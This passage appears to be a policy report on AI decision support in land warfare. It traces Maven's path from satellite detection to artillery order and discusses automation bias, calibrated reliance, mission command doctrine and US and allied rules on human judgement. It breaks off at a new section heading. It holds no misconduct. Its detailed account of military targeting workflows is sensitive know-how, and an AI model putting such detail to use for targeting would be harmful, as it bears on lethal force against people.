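# Trusting Machine Recommendations in Land Warfare: Artificial Intelligence, Soldier Judgement and Human Adaptability

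## How does a land commander reach a decision, and what do machines now contribute?

A decision support system is software that analyses data and offers a human a label, a ranking, a forecast or a plan to accept or reject. Armies have used computers to aim guns and count supplies for decades. Since about 2020, the US Army and several other forces have also used software in their headquarters to pick out vehicles in satellite pictures, summarise intelligence reports and draft options for an attack. An output from such software is a recommendation when someone has to act on it or refuse it.

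Officers and researchers disagree about how much weight a commander should give machine recommendations. The answer depends partly on what a commander's decision involves, because a tool that does one part well may be of little help with another.

### A headquarters at work

A land commander may lead a battalion of several hundred soldiers, a brigade of a few thousand, a division of ten thousand or more, or a corps of several divisions. The commander's staff includes officers for intelligence, operations, supply, communications and "fires", the army's word for artillery and missiles. The staff gathers information, works out options and writes orders, while the commander decides and answers for the result. Under *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on command, a commander who delegates authority to subordinates remains solely responsible for what they do with it.

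When there is time to plan, a US Army staff follows the military decision-making process. *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older Army manual, lists the same seven steps as The Lightning Press, which publishes a current handbook for staff officers. Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to seize a bridge within two days.

1. Receipt of mission. The staff collects maps and reports, works out how many hours it has, and sends a warning order so that the battalions can start getting ready.
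2. Mission analysis. The staff establishes what the order requires, including tasks that nobody wrote down (someone has to clear the mines on the approach road). It separates what it knows about the enemy and the ground from what it is assuming.
3. Course of action development. A course of action is one candidate plan. The staff drafts several: an attack straight down the road, say, and a night crossing upstream.
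4. Course of action analysis, or war-gaming. Officers play each candidate move by move against a colleague who acts as the enemy, and note where it breaks.
5. Course of action comparison. The staff scores the candidates against criteria such as speed, risk and ammunition.
6. Course of action approval. The commander picks one, alters one or sends the staff back to work.
7. Orders production. The staff turns the choice into instructions for each unit.

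The Lightning Press handbook gives sixteen pages to mission analysis, twelve to developing options, twelve to war-gaming them, and two to approval. Page counts are only a crude guide to where the work lies, but by the time a commander chooses, other people have already settled which facts matter and which options to present. Software used in the early steps can therefore shape a decision even if it plays no part in the approval.

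Staffs do not always carry out the military decision-making process well. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) introduced a handbook from the Army's lessons-learned centre that aimed to reverse poor performance at the service's large training exercises. The handbook recommended practising the process beforehand, since staffs that had done so did better in the exercises. Many users of any tool that speeds up planning will therefore not have mastered the process by hand.

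Targeting runs alongside planning and is usually much faster. The targeting cycle is the sequence of finding, identifying, approving, striking and assessing a target. The U.S. Army's targeting manual divides it into four steps: decide, detect, deliver and assess. An appendix to *FM 3-60 (FM 6-20-10)* uses a longer sequence for pursuing a single target: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff teach all the services a six-phase version, which begins with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the strike.

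In the Army's four-word version, "decide" comes before "detect", so the commander approves three documents before anyone finds a target. A high-payoff target list names the kinds of enemy equipment whose loss would help the operation most. Target selection standards set how accurate and recent a report must be before anyone may fire on the target. An attack guidance matrix matches kinds of target to weapons and timing. If an enemy launcher appears overnight, the officers on shift apply judgements the commander made the day before.

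Plans usually have to change, and the U.S. Army's doctrine of mission command allows for that. Under it, a commander states the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. The Army traces the doctrine to Prussian reformers who concluded, after Napoleon beat their army at Jena, that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. People disagree about how well it suits an army with networked headquarters.

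Commander's intent is the short statement of purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. According to the same manual, it should be brief enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. A lieutenant who finds the bridge destroyed and cannot reach the brigade by radio has a duty to look for another way to get the force across the river.

### One detection, from satellite to gun

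The Maven Smart System is the US military's best-known decision support system. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring artificial intelligence to its forces. The system's main contractor is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a single map-based screen that combines drone video, satellite and radar images, signals intelligence and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version in 2024. Before Maven, staff manually transferred detections between eight or nine separate systems, according to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

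A targeting officer at XVIII Airborne Corps, which did the most to develop the system, has given the fullest public description of the path a detection takes. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes the corps's practice as of mid-2023.

A land commander's decision starts with a satellite image, either an ordinary photograph or a synthetic-aperture radar picture, which a computer assembles from radar echoes. Radar works at night and through cloud. One satellite pass can cover hundreds of kilometres, far more than an analyst could search by eye quickly enough to be useful.

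A computer-vision model then processes the image. Developers train the model on many pictures in which people have marked the objects, until it can draw a box around a similar object in a new picture and label it. The corps has tested models on missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships, among other classes. On a Maven screen, a labelled yellow box appears around something on the ground.

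Detection models of this kind also give each box a confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1, for how closely that patch of the image matches what the model learned about the class. Someone sets a threshold, and boxes that score below it do not appear. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 yields 200 boxes, of which 120 contain real launchers, and raising it to 0.8 leaves 90 boxes, of which 80 contain real launchers. The higher threshold removes 70 false boxes, but it also removes the boxes around 40 real launchers. Analysts can take a score of 0.9 to mean that nine boxes in ten are right only if someone has tested the model on similar pictures and found that rate. Neither CSIS nor the corps's targeting officer gives Maven's scores or thresholds, so an outsider cannot tell how many false boxes its analysts see.

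Human analysts then accept or reject each detection, and their verdicts are used to improve the model. If they confirm that an object is a launcher, the staff separately checks whether the commander wants to hit it by comparing the detection with the target list, the selection standards and the attack guidance. Even if the analyst is right about the object, the strike could still be wrong because the launcher is a low priority, the report is too old, or a school stands next to it.

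Detections that pass go to Maven's Target Workbench, which ranks them by priority. According to CSIS, a recommendation algorithm also proposes and ranks the units that could strike a given target, and the operator can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

The last step is the fires order. Once a human approves, Maven sends the target data and the order to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, the program the Army and Marine Corps use to direct their artillery. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) point out that this direct connection removes the need to retype data, which was slow and prone to error. After the strike, analysts use new images to judge whether it worked.

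OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early run of the whole chain. On a summer evening in 2020, at the corps's base in North Carolina, software flagged a decommissioned tank in a satellite image and prompted soldiers to confirm it. Once they had, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the corps's first experiment with Maven, that August, did not go especially well, but that by 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. In January 2023 the corps sent targets from North Carolina to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds. It also passed a track to an air operations centre, and a B-52 dropped live bombs on a range at the corps's base.

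Arrangements like this one have a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the machine's output before it takes effect. The volume of output limits how closely that person can check each item. In June 2023 the corps ran an exercise called "1,000 Decisions an Hour", which fed analysts thousands of detections to put them under stress. At a thousand decisions an hour, a single analyst would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, and twenty analysts sharing the work equally would have 72 seconds. A minute is enough time to look closely at a picture, but not to ask for another one.

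### Labels, forecasts and plans

Maven began with labels, but it now also uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to CSIS, a former chief technology officer of Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that a decision support system can show a supply planner which units will probably run short of ammunition, with options for resupplying them. It can also alert a senior commander to unusual enemy behaviour, suggest ways to deter it and assess the risk.

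These outputs look alike on a screen, but a commander can check them to very different degrees.

A label classifies an object that already exists, for example as a tank. An analyst can check it by enlarging the image, comparing it with yesterday's, looking at the same spot by radar or sending a drone. Someone can find out within minutes whether the label is right, often before anybody acts, and the answer does not depend on what the commander does next. This is also why the corps could improve its models so quickly, since each accepted or rejected box tested the model against a known result.

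However, an inflatable decoy may fool the analyst as thoroughly as the model. Even a correct label of "tank" does not establish whose tank it is, whether the crew is trying to surrender, or whether destroying it serves the operation.

A forecast is a claim about the future, such as where the enemy will go. Suppose the software predicts that an enemy battalion will cross the river at the northern ford tonight. No sensor can confirm this, because it has not happened yet. The staff can check the evidence behind the forecast, for instance whether there really are bridging vehicles in the woods near the ford, and can track how accurate the software is over many forecasts. But they can fully test this forecast only by waiting until morning, which is too late for the commander's decision.

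Acting on the forecast also makes it hard to judge whether the forecast was right. If the brigade moves its guns to cover the northern ford and the enemy notices, the enemy may cross in the south. The forecast then looks wrong, even though it was right about what the enemy originally intended. If the enemy still crosses in the north, the forecast looks right, but the enemy may now have different reasons for crossing there. Weather forecasters do not have this problem, because preparing for rain does not affect whether it rains.

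A generated plan is harder still to judge, because that takes causal reasoning, which means working out what produces an event and so what would happen if someone acted differently. To know that a plan was the best available, a commander would have to see how the alternatives turned out, but the brigade can attack only once. Even the result of that attack is an unreliable measure of the plan, since it depends partly on luck and on the enemy's mistakes.

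A staff can check some parts of a plan by calculation, such as whether there is enough fuel, whether the bridge can bear the weight of the vehicles and whether the column can cover the distance before dawn. It can therefore check a ranking of weapons by range and flight time fairly reliably, even though the ranking is a small plan. The remaining parts are assumptions about the enemy, which war-gaming tests only against a colleague's idea of the enemy.

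The risk of error also grows with each assumption. If a plan depends on four independent judgements, each with a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all four are correct is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. A fluent paragraph of text does not show this calculation, whereas the label on a yellow box at least appears next to the picture it came from.

Language models summarise reports, write orders and compare alternatives, according to Reid (2026) in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. Reid also describes programs known as agents, which can carry out a series of such tasks with little direction: one retrieves information, another develops options for which forces to send, and a third combines the results. These tasks cover much of the work in the seven-step process between receiving the mission and presenting the commander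 with a choice. A reviewer who sees only the final document has no natural point at which to catch an early error.

### What units had by late 2026

The tools have spread unevenly, and Maven has spread furthest. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare) held Maven licences by early 2026. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers that it had roughly 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's statement that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense announced that Maven would become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. US forces used it in the 2026 war against Iran.

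Maven has also reached formations below the large headquarters. The Kentucky National Guard describes an artillery brigade that used it in its daily routine while deployed in the Middle East. *The Brain of the Battlefield*, published by DVIDS, the US military's own media service, describes V Corps using it in a NATO exercise as a "digital spotter" that flags vehicles in surveillance video.

Claude, a language model from Anthropic, has supplied Maven's text functions, but this arrangement is less settled than the rest of the system. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the terms of use, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which requires vendors to remove Claude from products for Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Whatever the outcome, an officer who has spent a year learning where the model tends to go wrong may have to start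 again with a different model behind the same interface.

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's broader project to replace the networks and software on which its units pass information and orders. It has four layers: transport (the radios and satellite links), infrastructure (the computers), data, and applications. Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, describes the aim as a single network that weapons, sensors, devices and applications across the force can share. Machine recommendations arrive through the upper layers. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, reported for the Army on trials at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which the 4th Infantry Division trained models to review sensor data and nominate targets, and the commander then decided whether to order a fire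 mission.

NGC2 was leaving the prototype stage in the second half of 2026. The 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions had experimented with it for more than a year. In July it went through a ten-day exercise in the California desert with about 10,000 participants, after which Army officials declared it "ready to scale". The 4th Infantry Division's commander was more reserved, calling it "functional but not optimized" (quoted in Terrill, 2026, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*). Some of the hardware had performed poorly in the heat.

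Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, reported that the corps was then getting only the transport and infrastructure layers, with data and applications to follow. A soldier there could therefore have NGC2 equipment but receive no machine recommendations. I Corps, which faces the Pacific, was due to get all four layers, with the first software in October 2026. Its commander hoped to equip the whole corps by the end of fiscal 2027 but said the pace depended on resources outside his control. The Army was still buying the applications, and Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, reported contracts worth $93.6 million that October.

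TITAN, the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, is a ground station that takes in data from satellites, high-altitude craft, aircraft and ground sensors, and uses machine learning to turn them into intelligence and targeting information for the unit it accompanies. The 1st Multi-Domain Task Force, a formation that specialises in long-range strikes and electronic warfare, has received it. Reid adds that the Army had not yet brought tools like TITAN and Maven to all its combat formations.

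*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of how people respond to machine advice, describes two Ukrainian systems, Delta and Kropyva, as ways to consolidate and query data from battlefield sensors and to provide algorithmic recommendations based on that data. Delta is best known as a shared digital map of the battlefield, and Kropyva as a tablet program for artillery crews. Ukrainian forces use both in the war against Russia, so neither is a prototype in the sense that NGC2 was in 2026. Kahn and colleagues do not say how many units have them or how much of the advice comes from machine learning rather than ordinary calculation. The difference matters because when a program calculates a gun's angle from range and wind, a trained gunner can check the answer by hand.

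Storage and computing power are scarcer closer to the front. An Army project manager told Heininger that they hardly constrain AI at the strategic level, but that "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story". Many Army units are also not organised to use more data, according to *The Army wants its units to use more data* (Myers, 2026). For most soldiers in late 2026, then, machine recommendations went to a headquarters above them and reached them as orders.

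### Relying too much and relying too little

Automation bias means following a machine's recommendation when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Kahn and colleagues call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission.

An error of commission might begin with Maven labelling a long vehicle under a tarpaulin as a missile launcher. The analyst, who would have hesitated over the bare image, accepts the label, and the guns fire on a timber lorry. An error of omission might begin with an enemy battery hidden beneath camouflage nets of a kind absent from the model's training pictures. Maven doesn't flag the battery, and the staff routes a column past it without sending anyone to look. Errors of omission are harder to notice afterwards because, unlike a false label, a missed battery leaves no record to review until it opens fire.

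Algorithm aversion, the opposite failure, is rejecting a machine's recommendation when it is right and the evidence favours it. An artillery officer who wasted rounds on a decoy last week may dismiss this week's correct detection, even though the tool has been right far more often than the officer's own spotters. Kahn and colleagues give a naval example. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own judgement. The example suggests that human override does not always make a system safer.

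A commander wants calibrated reliance, which means relying on a tool as much as its accuracy in the present conditions warrants. This is difficult because accuracy can change with conditions. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven, Probasco (2024) recounts that soldiers noticed a detection algorithm getting worse as the weather changed. It still worked, so it would have been a mistake to discard it or to trust it as much as before. The soldiers went to the developers, and together they improved its performance across different kinds of weather.

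That episode depended on the soldiers being able to compare the tool's labels with the pictures, and on the developers being close at hand during the exercise. If the tool had been forecasting enemy movements, soldiers might have taken months to notice a decline of the same size, if they noticed it at all.

### What the disagreement is about

Senior American officers say that people will go on making the decisions. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," wrote Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, in a March 2026 post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote. He added that AI tools can turn work that took hours or days into seconds. The dispute is over what the human should do in those seconds. Both sides can cite the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance that the service issued in October, which calls on the force to "sense, decide, move, and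 strike faster" and holds that war "remains a human contest of wills". Officers who would rely more on the machine argue that a commander who re-examines every recommendation loses the time the tool saved, against an enemy who may be less scrupulous, and that tired people under fire make plenty of errors of their own. Those who would rely more on the soldier answer that an enemy deliberately hides, deceives and changes its methods, so past data is least useful in the situations where advice matters most. They add that no number of correct labels shows that a system understands why an opponent does anything. Reid favours using the tools heavily while training soldiers to fight when the tools are wrong or unavailable. The two sides can do much to settle their dispute over labels by counting errors, but they have much less to count for forecasts and plans.

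## What do doctrine and official rules say about who decides?

American, British, Australian and NATO rules on military AI all leave decisions with people. The rules differ in wording and scope, and none specifies how much weight a person should give a machine's recommendation. The best-known American rule does not apply to most recommendations.

### The Army's manual on command

The U.S. Army published its *Mission Command* manual (ADP 6-0) in July 2019, about a year before XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, list the manual's seven principles, including competence, mutual trust and a willingness to accept risk. Machine advice bears most directly on disciplined initiative, a subordinate's duty to act within the commander's intent when the plan no longer fits. The subordinate has to notice that the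 situation has changed, and someone who follows the battle on a screen may notice only what the software displays.

In the manual, a staff turns data into information and information into knowledge, and a commander then applies judgement to reach an understanding on which to act. A yellow box on a Maven screen belongs near the start of that sequence. A language model's paragraph about what the enemy intends reads like the understanding that comes at the end, even though no commander has yet applied judgement.

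The superior decides how much freedom a subordinate gets. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) quotes the manual's definition of mission command, which calls for decentralised execution "appropriate to the situation". The circumstances the manual lists as favouring tighter control include a predictable situation, a new team and restrictive rules of engagement. An unpredictable situation and an experienced, trusted team favour looser control.

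The Army has since published guidance on AI, but mostly on how to adopt it. *Outpacing the Pacing Threat* (Pharathikoune, 2026) sets out six steps for bringing AI into corps and division operations, with practical uses in every part of a headquarters' work. It shares good practice but lacks the authority of a doctrine manual. Matei, a professor at Purdue University, and Reed, an Army intelligence warrant officer, want the Army to explicitly include AI-enabled decision support in its mission command doctrine.

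### A directive about weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the source of the most familiar American wording on human control, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

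The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term", on the grounds that no single level of judgement suits every case. The 2018 paper added that people can exercise judgement without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, objected that the Pentagon had kept the phrase from the 2012 version and missed a chance to clear up its ambiguity.

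Flexibility is useful in practice because a gun that shoots down incoming rockets has to fire within seconds, whereas officers can often take time to discuss a strike on a command post. But when the standard depends on context, an inspector would struggle to show that a particular commander had exercised too little judgement.

For machine advice, the scope of the directive matters more than the vagueness of the phrase. The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and on an ordinary reading a headquarters program that labels pictures or drafts plans is not a weapon system. But the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon can include one that finds possible targets, points them out to its operator and ranks them. The rules therefore cover a target cue in the sight of an armoured vehicle but do not clearly cover the same cue on a Maven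 screen, even though Maven can pass the resulting order directly to the artillery's software.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Under the directive's present terms, the services would then have to test the software in realistic conditions against an enemy taking countermeasures, give it an interface that trained operators readily understand, and certify that those operators had completed the training. However, if the Pentagon classed the software as semi-autonomous because a human still selects the targets, it would not need the review by three senior officials that most autonomous weapons require before development and again before fielding. Trained analysts would still have no rule for weighing a doubtful label.

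US personnel who take machine advice do come under more general rules. In 2020 the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles for the department's use of AI, in weapons and elsewhere, and the 2023 directive repeats them. The first requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for how they use AI. Another requires the relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology. The standard for recommendations, like the one for weapons, therefore depends on what someone considers appropriate.

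The directive may have changed since. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so the wording discussed here is from 2023. The memorandum holds commanders accountable for the use of AI, but that clause concerns civil liberties and surveillance. Decision support is more likely to come under two other orders in the memorandum, one for a general policy on AI in national security systems and one for a training curriculum on what AI can and cannot do.

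Some members of Congress have noticed the gap. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports on a letter in which Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, asked what protections the new directive would contain against the risks of hasty adoption. He listed the use of targeting recommendations from decision support systems as one of those risks.

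The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to define "appropriate". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require that humans be able to supervise and stop a system, and would require records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. For a commander who takes machine advice, the repository could be more useful than the definition, because nobody can know how often a tool is wrong without a record of its failures. The bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work against an adaptive enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

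### Allied wording

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, compares the American phrase with its British and NATO counterparts. Britain's rulebook for military AI is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). NATO adopted its principles of responsible use in 2021 and revised them in 2024. Australia issued its Defence AI Policy in March 2026. A fifth text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, began as an American initiative in 2023. More than fifty states had endorsed this non-binding declaration by the end of 2024.

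| Text | What it asks of people | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Weapons |
| UK JSP 936 | "appropriate human oversight" | Military AI generally |
| NATO principles | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Military AI generally |
| Australian Defence AI Policy | Lawful use, values-based principles, proportionate controls | Military AI generally |
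| Political Declaration | Training that lets personnel judge a system's use in context | Military AI generally |

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, while the other four documents also apply to advice. NATO uses the same phrase as the Pentagon's 2020 principles. The British word "oversight" fits a person watching a system that acts by itself better than it fits a brigade commander reading a list of suggested targets. JSP 936 also requires each part of the defence ministry to name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. The Political Declaration comes closest to addressing reliance. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias.

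According to the Cove article, the allied formulas are based on the same law, which requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. The formulas differ in the procedures, training and record-keeping they imply.

Australia has principles but no operating standard, and the article illustrates the result with a scene. A partner country's model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The Australian officer has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander asks whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own, and nobody has a prepared answer. The article reports that, in practice, Australians deployed with a coalition follow whichever standard the partner built into the tool. The only people who know how often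 a score of 0.94 turns out to be right may be in the partner's army.

The article's main proposal is a matrix that combines five phases of targeting, three tempos and three roles for the AI. The phases run from surveillance to assessing the strike, and the tempos from deliberate to time-sensitive. The AI's roles range from decision support to a recommendation that the machine also carries out. Each of the 45 combinations would have its own procedure. The article gives none of these procedures, but having separate ones would allow for the difference between a planner with two days and a watch officer with ninety seconds, which a single phrase cannot do.

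The article also raises the question of what happens when the software changes. Australia reviews new weapons and methods of warfare for lawfulness before it acquires them, as Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires. Lawyers have not settled whether a decision support system needs another review each time its developer retrains or replaces the model. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic showed that a replacement can suddenly become necessary.

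### Chinese writing on command

China has a different command tradition. In the People's Liberation Army, a commander shares authority with a political commissar, and a Communist Party committee makes the important decisions collectively. Since about 2015, the Chinese military press has complained that some officers cannot judge a situation, grasp a superior's intent or make a decision. An army with those worries has reason to want machines that make up for weak junior officers, but equally good reason to use the same machines to keep decisions at headquarters.

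Jensen and Kwon describe the Chinese concept of "intelligentized warfare" as a response to the volume and speed of information in modern war, much like its American equivalents. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, mentions recent Chinese military thinkers who favour using new technology to allow more flexibility and local initiative. China's official position since 2021 has been that weapons should remain under human control. Public writings are a poor guide to what a Chinese battalion commander may decide in practice, and China's centralised politics are not enough reason to assume that it will centralise military decisions.

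### Initiative and central control

According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, Prussian generals developed mission command in the nineteenth century mainly because distance and speed had made it impossible to direct a battle from the centre. Modern networks weaken that reason, and in 1996 an American officer predicted that mission command would disappear once every company command had digital equipment.

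Matei and Reed expect the opposite and explain how it might happen in an article for *Parameters*, the US Army War College's journal. They argue that mission command works because information is unevenly spread. Units in the field send detailed reports up to headquarters, which sends back a short statement of purpose. They see this as a strength because research on information overload has found that more information improves decisions only up to a point and then makes them worse.

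Matei and Reed argue that headquarters currently manage the unevenness badly. Staff officers reconcile spreadsheets by hand, systems do not share data, and command posts make good use of only a small fraction of what they collect. Matei and Reed propose a two-stage remedy, which they call condensation and distillation.

Condensation turns raw material into structured records. Computer vision picks out roads, waterways and buildings in drone footage. A graph database stores the links between people, places and events so an analyst can trace them. A vector database stores reports and pictures by meaning, so a search can find related items that share no keywords.

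Distillation then searches those records for answers to the commander's critical information requirements, the few questions whose answers are most likely to affect a decision. Software agents can also rank courses of action or combine many reports into one. In Matei and Reed's example, instead of forty updates about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander gets a single message that the main supply route is out and that the software recommends an alternative within four hours.

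The final step of the argument is that more processing by machines should give the people at the front more freedom to take the initiative. A short message can get through a jammed or weak network that would block a video feed. A junior leader who receives only what matters can act on it without studying the whole battle or calling headquarters for help.

The argument is stronger on speed than on initiative. Matei and Reed cite a simulation by engineering students at West Point in which AI decision aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing at it by 30 per cent, from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. The article opens with a scene, identified in a note as fictional, in which a Ukrainian captain orders a strike after a single alert. Neither involves a subordinate who has to depart from a plan that has gone wrong.

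The bridge message gives the commander a recommendation but does not show whether the forty reports agreed or whether a few of them described damage on the alternative route too. The critical information requirements reflect what the commander thought would matter when the staff drew them up. If the enemy does something nobody asked about, a filter built on those requirements may leave it out, and the battalion will keep following a plan that no longer fits.

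Matei and Reed do provide for human review. They describe a French design in which the staff chooses three to five requirements. Simple rules raise alerts about events such as bridge damage, while people and machines together assess changes such as a shift in the enemy's posture. Reviewers then check how accurate the alerts were and adjust the thresholds. This division of labour is sensible, because a drone can confirm bridge damage, but the enemy's intentions have to be inferred. Their proposed measure of trust, how often commanders adopt the machine's recommendations, is less convincing, because a staff that accepted every recommendation, right or wrong, would get a perfect score.

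Jensen and Kwon also think that AI will strengthen mission command, provided that the Army changes how it educates its leaders. Kwon was a major general on the Army's headquarters staff when they wrote. They imagine a soldier giving a swarm of machines a purpose and limits, as a commander now briefs a subordinate. The swarm would return an estimate of how likely the mission is to succeed. The machines would need the shared examples that officers acquire through map exercises and war games, so Jensen and Kwon want the Army to record how its leaders make decisions and keep the results as data.

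The case against begins with the same upward flow of information. A general may have a live picture of the lieutenant's bridge, while the lieutenant has only a two-line summary of the division's battle. Ordering the lieutenant across will often seem quicker than waiting to see what the lieutenant does. Matei and Reed concede that senior commanders will be tempted to do this. The Defence Horizon Journal article reports the French Army's observation that some centralising digital tools "slow down, paralyse, or discourage subordinate initiative". ADP 6-0 could even seem to justify the interference, because its guidelines favour tighter control in predictable situations, and software that forecasts the enemy's moves makes a situation look predictable whether or not it is.

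An enemy can disrupt central control by jamming the network or breaking into it. Central control also failed to keep pace with events in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Jensen and Kwon trace the American revival of mission command after 2012 to that experience. The Defence Horizon Journal article concludes that commanders should move back and forth between control and delegation as an operation develops. This advice allows almost any behaviour, because it does not specify when a general with a good picture of the battle should stop giving orders.

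Units that share a model may also come to think alike. The Defence Horizon Journal article warns that algorithms trained on past data may narrow both how commanders interpret a situation and the range of options they consider. Jensen and Kwon's shared collection of examples could make this worse, because every unit's software would draw on it.

Suppose, for illustration, that three brigades each have a 20 per cent chance of mistaking an enemy feint for the main attack. If their staffs judge independently, the feint fools all three in 0.8 per cent of cases and none of them in about 51 per cent. If all three follow one model with the same error rate and the same data, the feint fools all three in 20 per cent of cases and none in the other 80 per cent. The shared model makes the brigades much easier to coordinate, but it also removes the chance that one of them will recognise the feint and warn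 the others. The real difference would be smaller, because human staffs are not independent either; their officers attended the same schools and learned the same seven steps. The risk is still serious, because an enemy who learns how to deceive one copy of the model can use the same method against every brigade that relies on it.

### What NGC2 has shown so far

The Army's new command network, NGC2, should be a good place to test these predictions. *The Army's Command-and-Control Reboot* (McFarlane, Ellis and Evans, 2026) presents it as an organisational innovation as well as a technical one. McFarlane commands I Corps and Ellis commands the 4th Infantry Division, so both have a stake in the network's success.

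The published results are mostly about speed and whether the equipment worked. Matei and Reed, citing an Army news story, write that NGC2 sped up communications, raised the tempo of operations and improved decisions at Project Convergence Capstone 5, an Army experiment in early 2025. The assessments of the July 2026 exercise in California were also about the network and its hardware. In the trials at Fort Carson, a commander remained in charge of each fire mission, but the Army's account does not show whether authority moved up or down the chain of command.

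Faster communication is compatible with either side's prediction, because a quicker network can help a lieutenant act sooner or a general interfere sooner. To tell which is happening, observers at an exercise would have to record which level of command made each decision, how often a headquarters overrode a unit below it, and how often a subordinate departed from the plan without asking. They could then cut the network for a few hours and see whether the battalions kept working towards the commander's intent or waited for it to be restored.

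The uneven rollout allows a rough comparison, because III Armored Corps started without the data and applications that I Corps is due to get. If initiative declined in I Corps but not in III Armored Corps, the applications would be a plausible cause, although the two corps also have different commanders and prepare for different wars.

### Where doctrine is silent

ADP 6-0 tells a lieutenant to act when the plan no longer fits. It does not cover a lieutenant who believes the plan no longer fits when the software indicates that it still does. A commander's intent will rarely help, because it describes the purpose of an operation, not the reliability of the evidence.

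None of the texts in the table settles whether officers must give a written reason when they reject a recommendation, when they accept one, or in both cases, either. If only rejections need a reason, a tired officer will find it easier to agree. A staff could adopt that practice without deciding to, simply because the software has a comment box beside the "reject" button and not the "accept" button.

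The Army's existing target selection standards could include rules for when to accept a machine's label. A commander could use them to require a second source for any machine detection made in fog, or for any class of vehicle on which the model has tested badly. The staff would then decide how to weigh the evidence before the ninety seconds began. Army doctrine has no comparable standard for a forecast of where the enemy will cross the river, or for a plan that depends on the forecast.

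## Why give machine recommendations more weight?

Doctrine allows a commander to rely heavily on a machine's forecast or plan. Supporters of heavy reliance argue that small staffs with good software now do the work of large ones, that programs draft plans faster and with fewer mistakes than people, and that an enemy will not wait while officers deliberate. Some of these claims rest on measurements, but the measurements are often narrower than the claims.

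### Twenty people instead of two thousand

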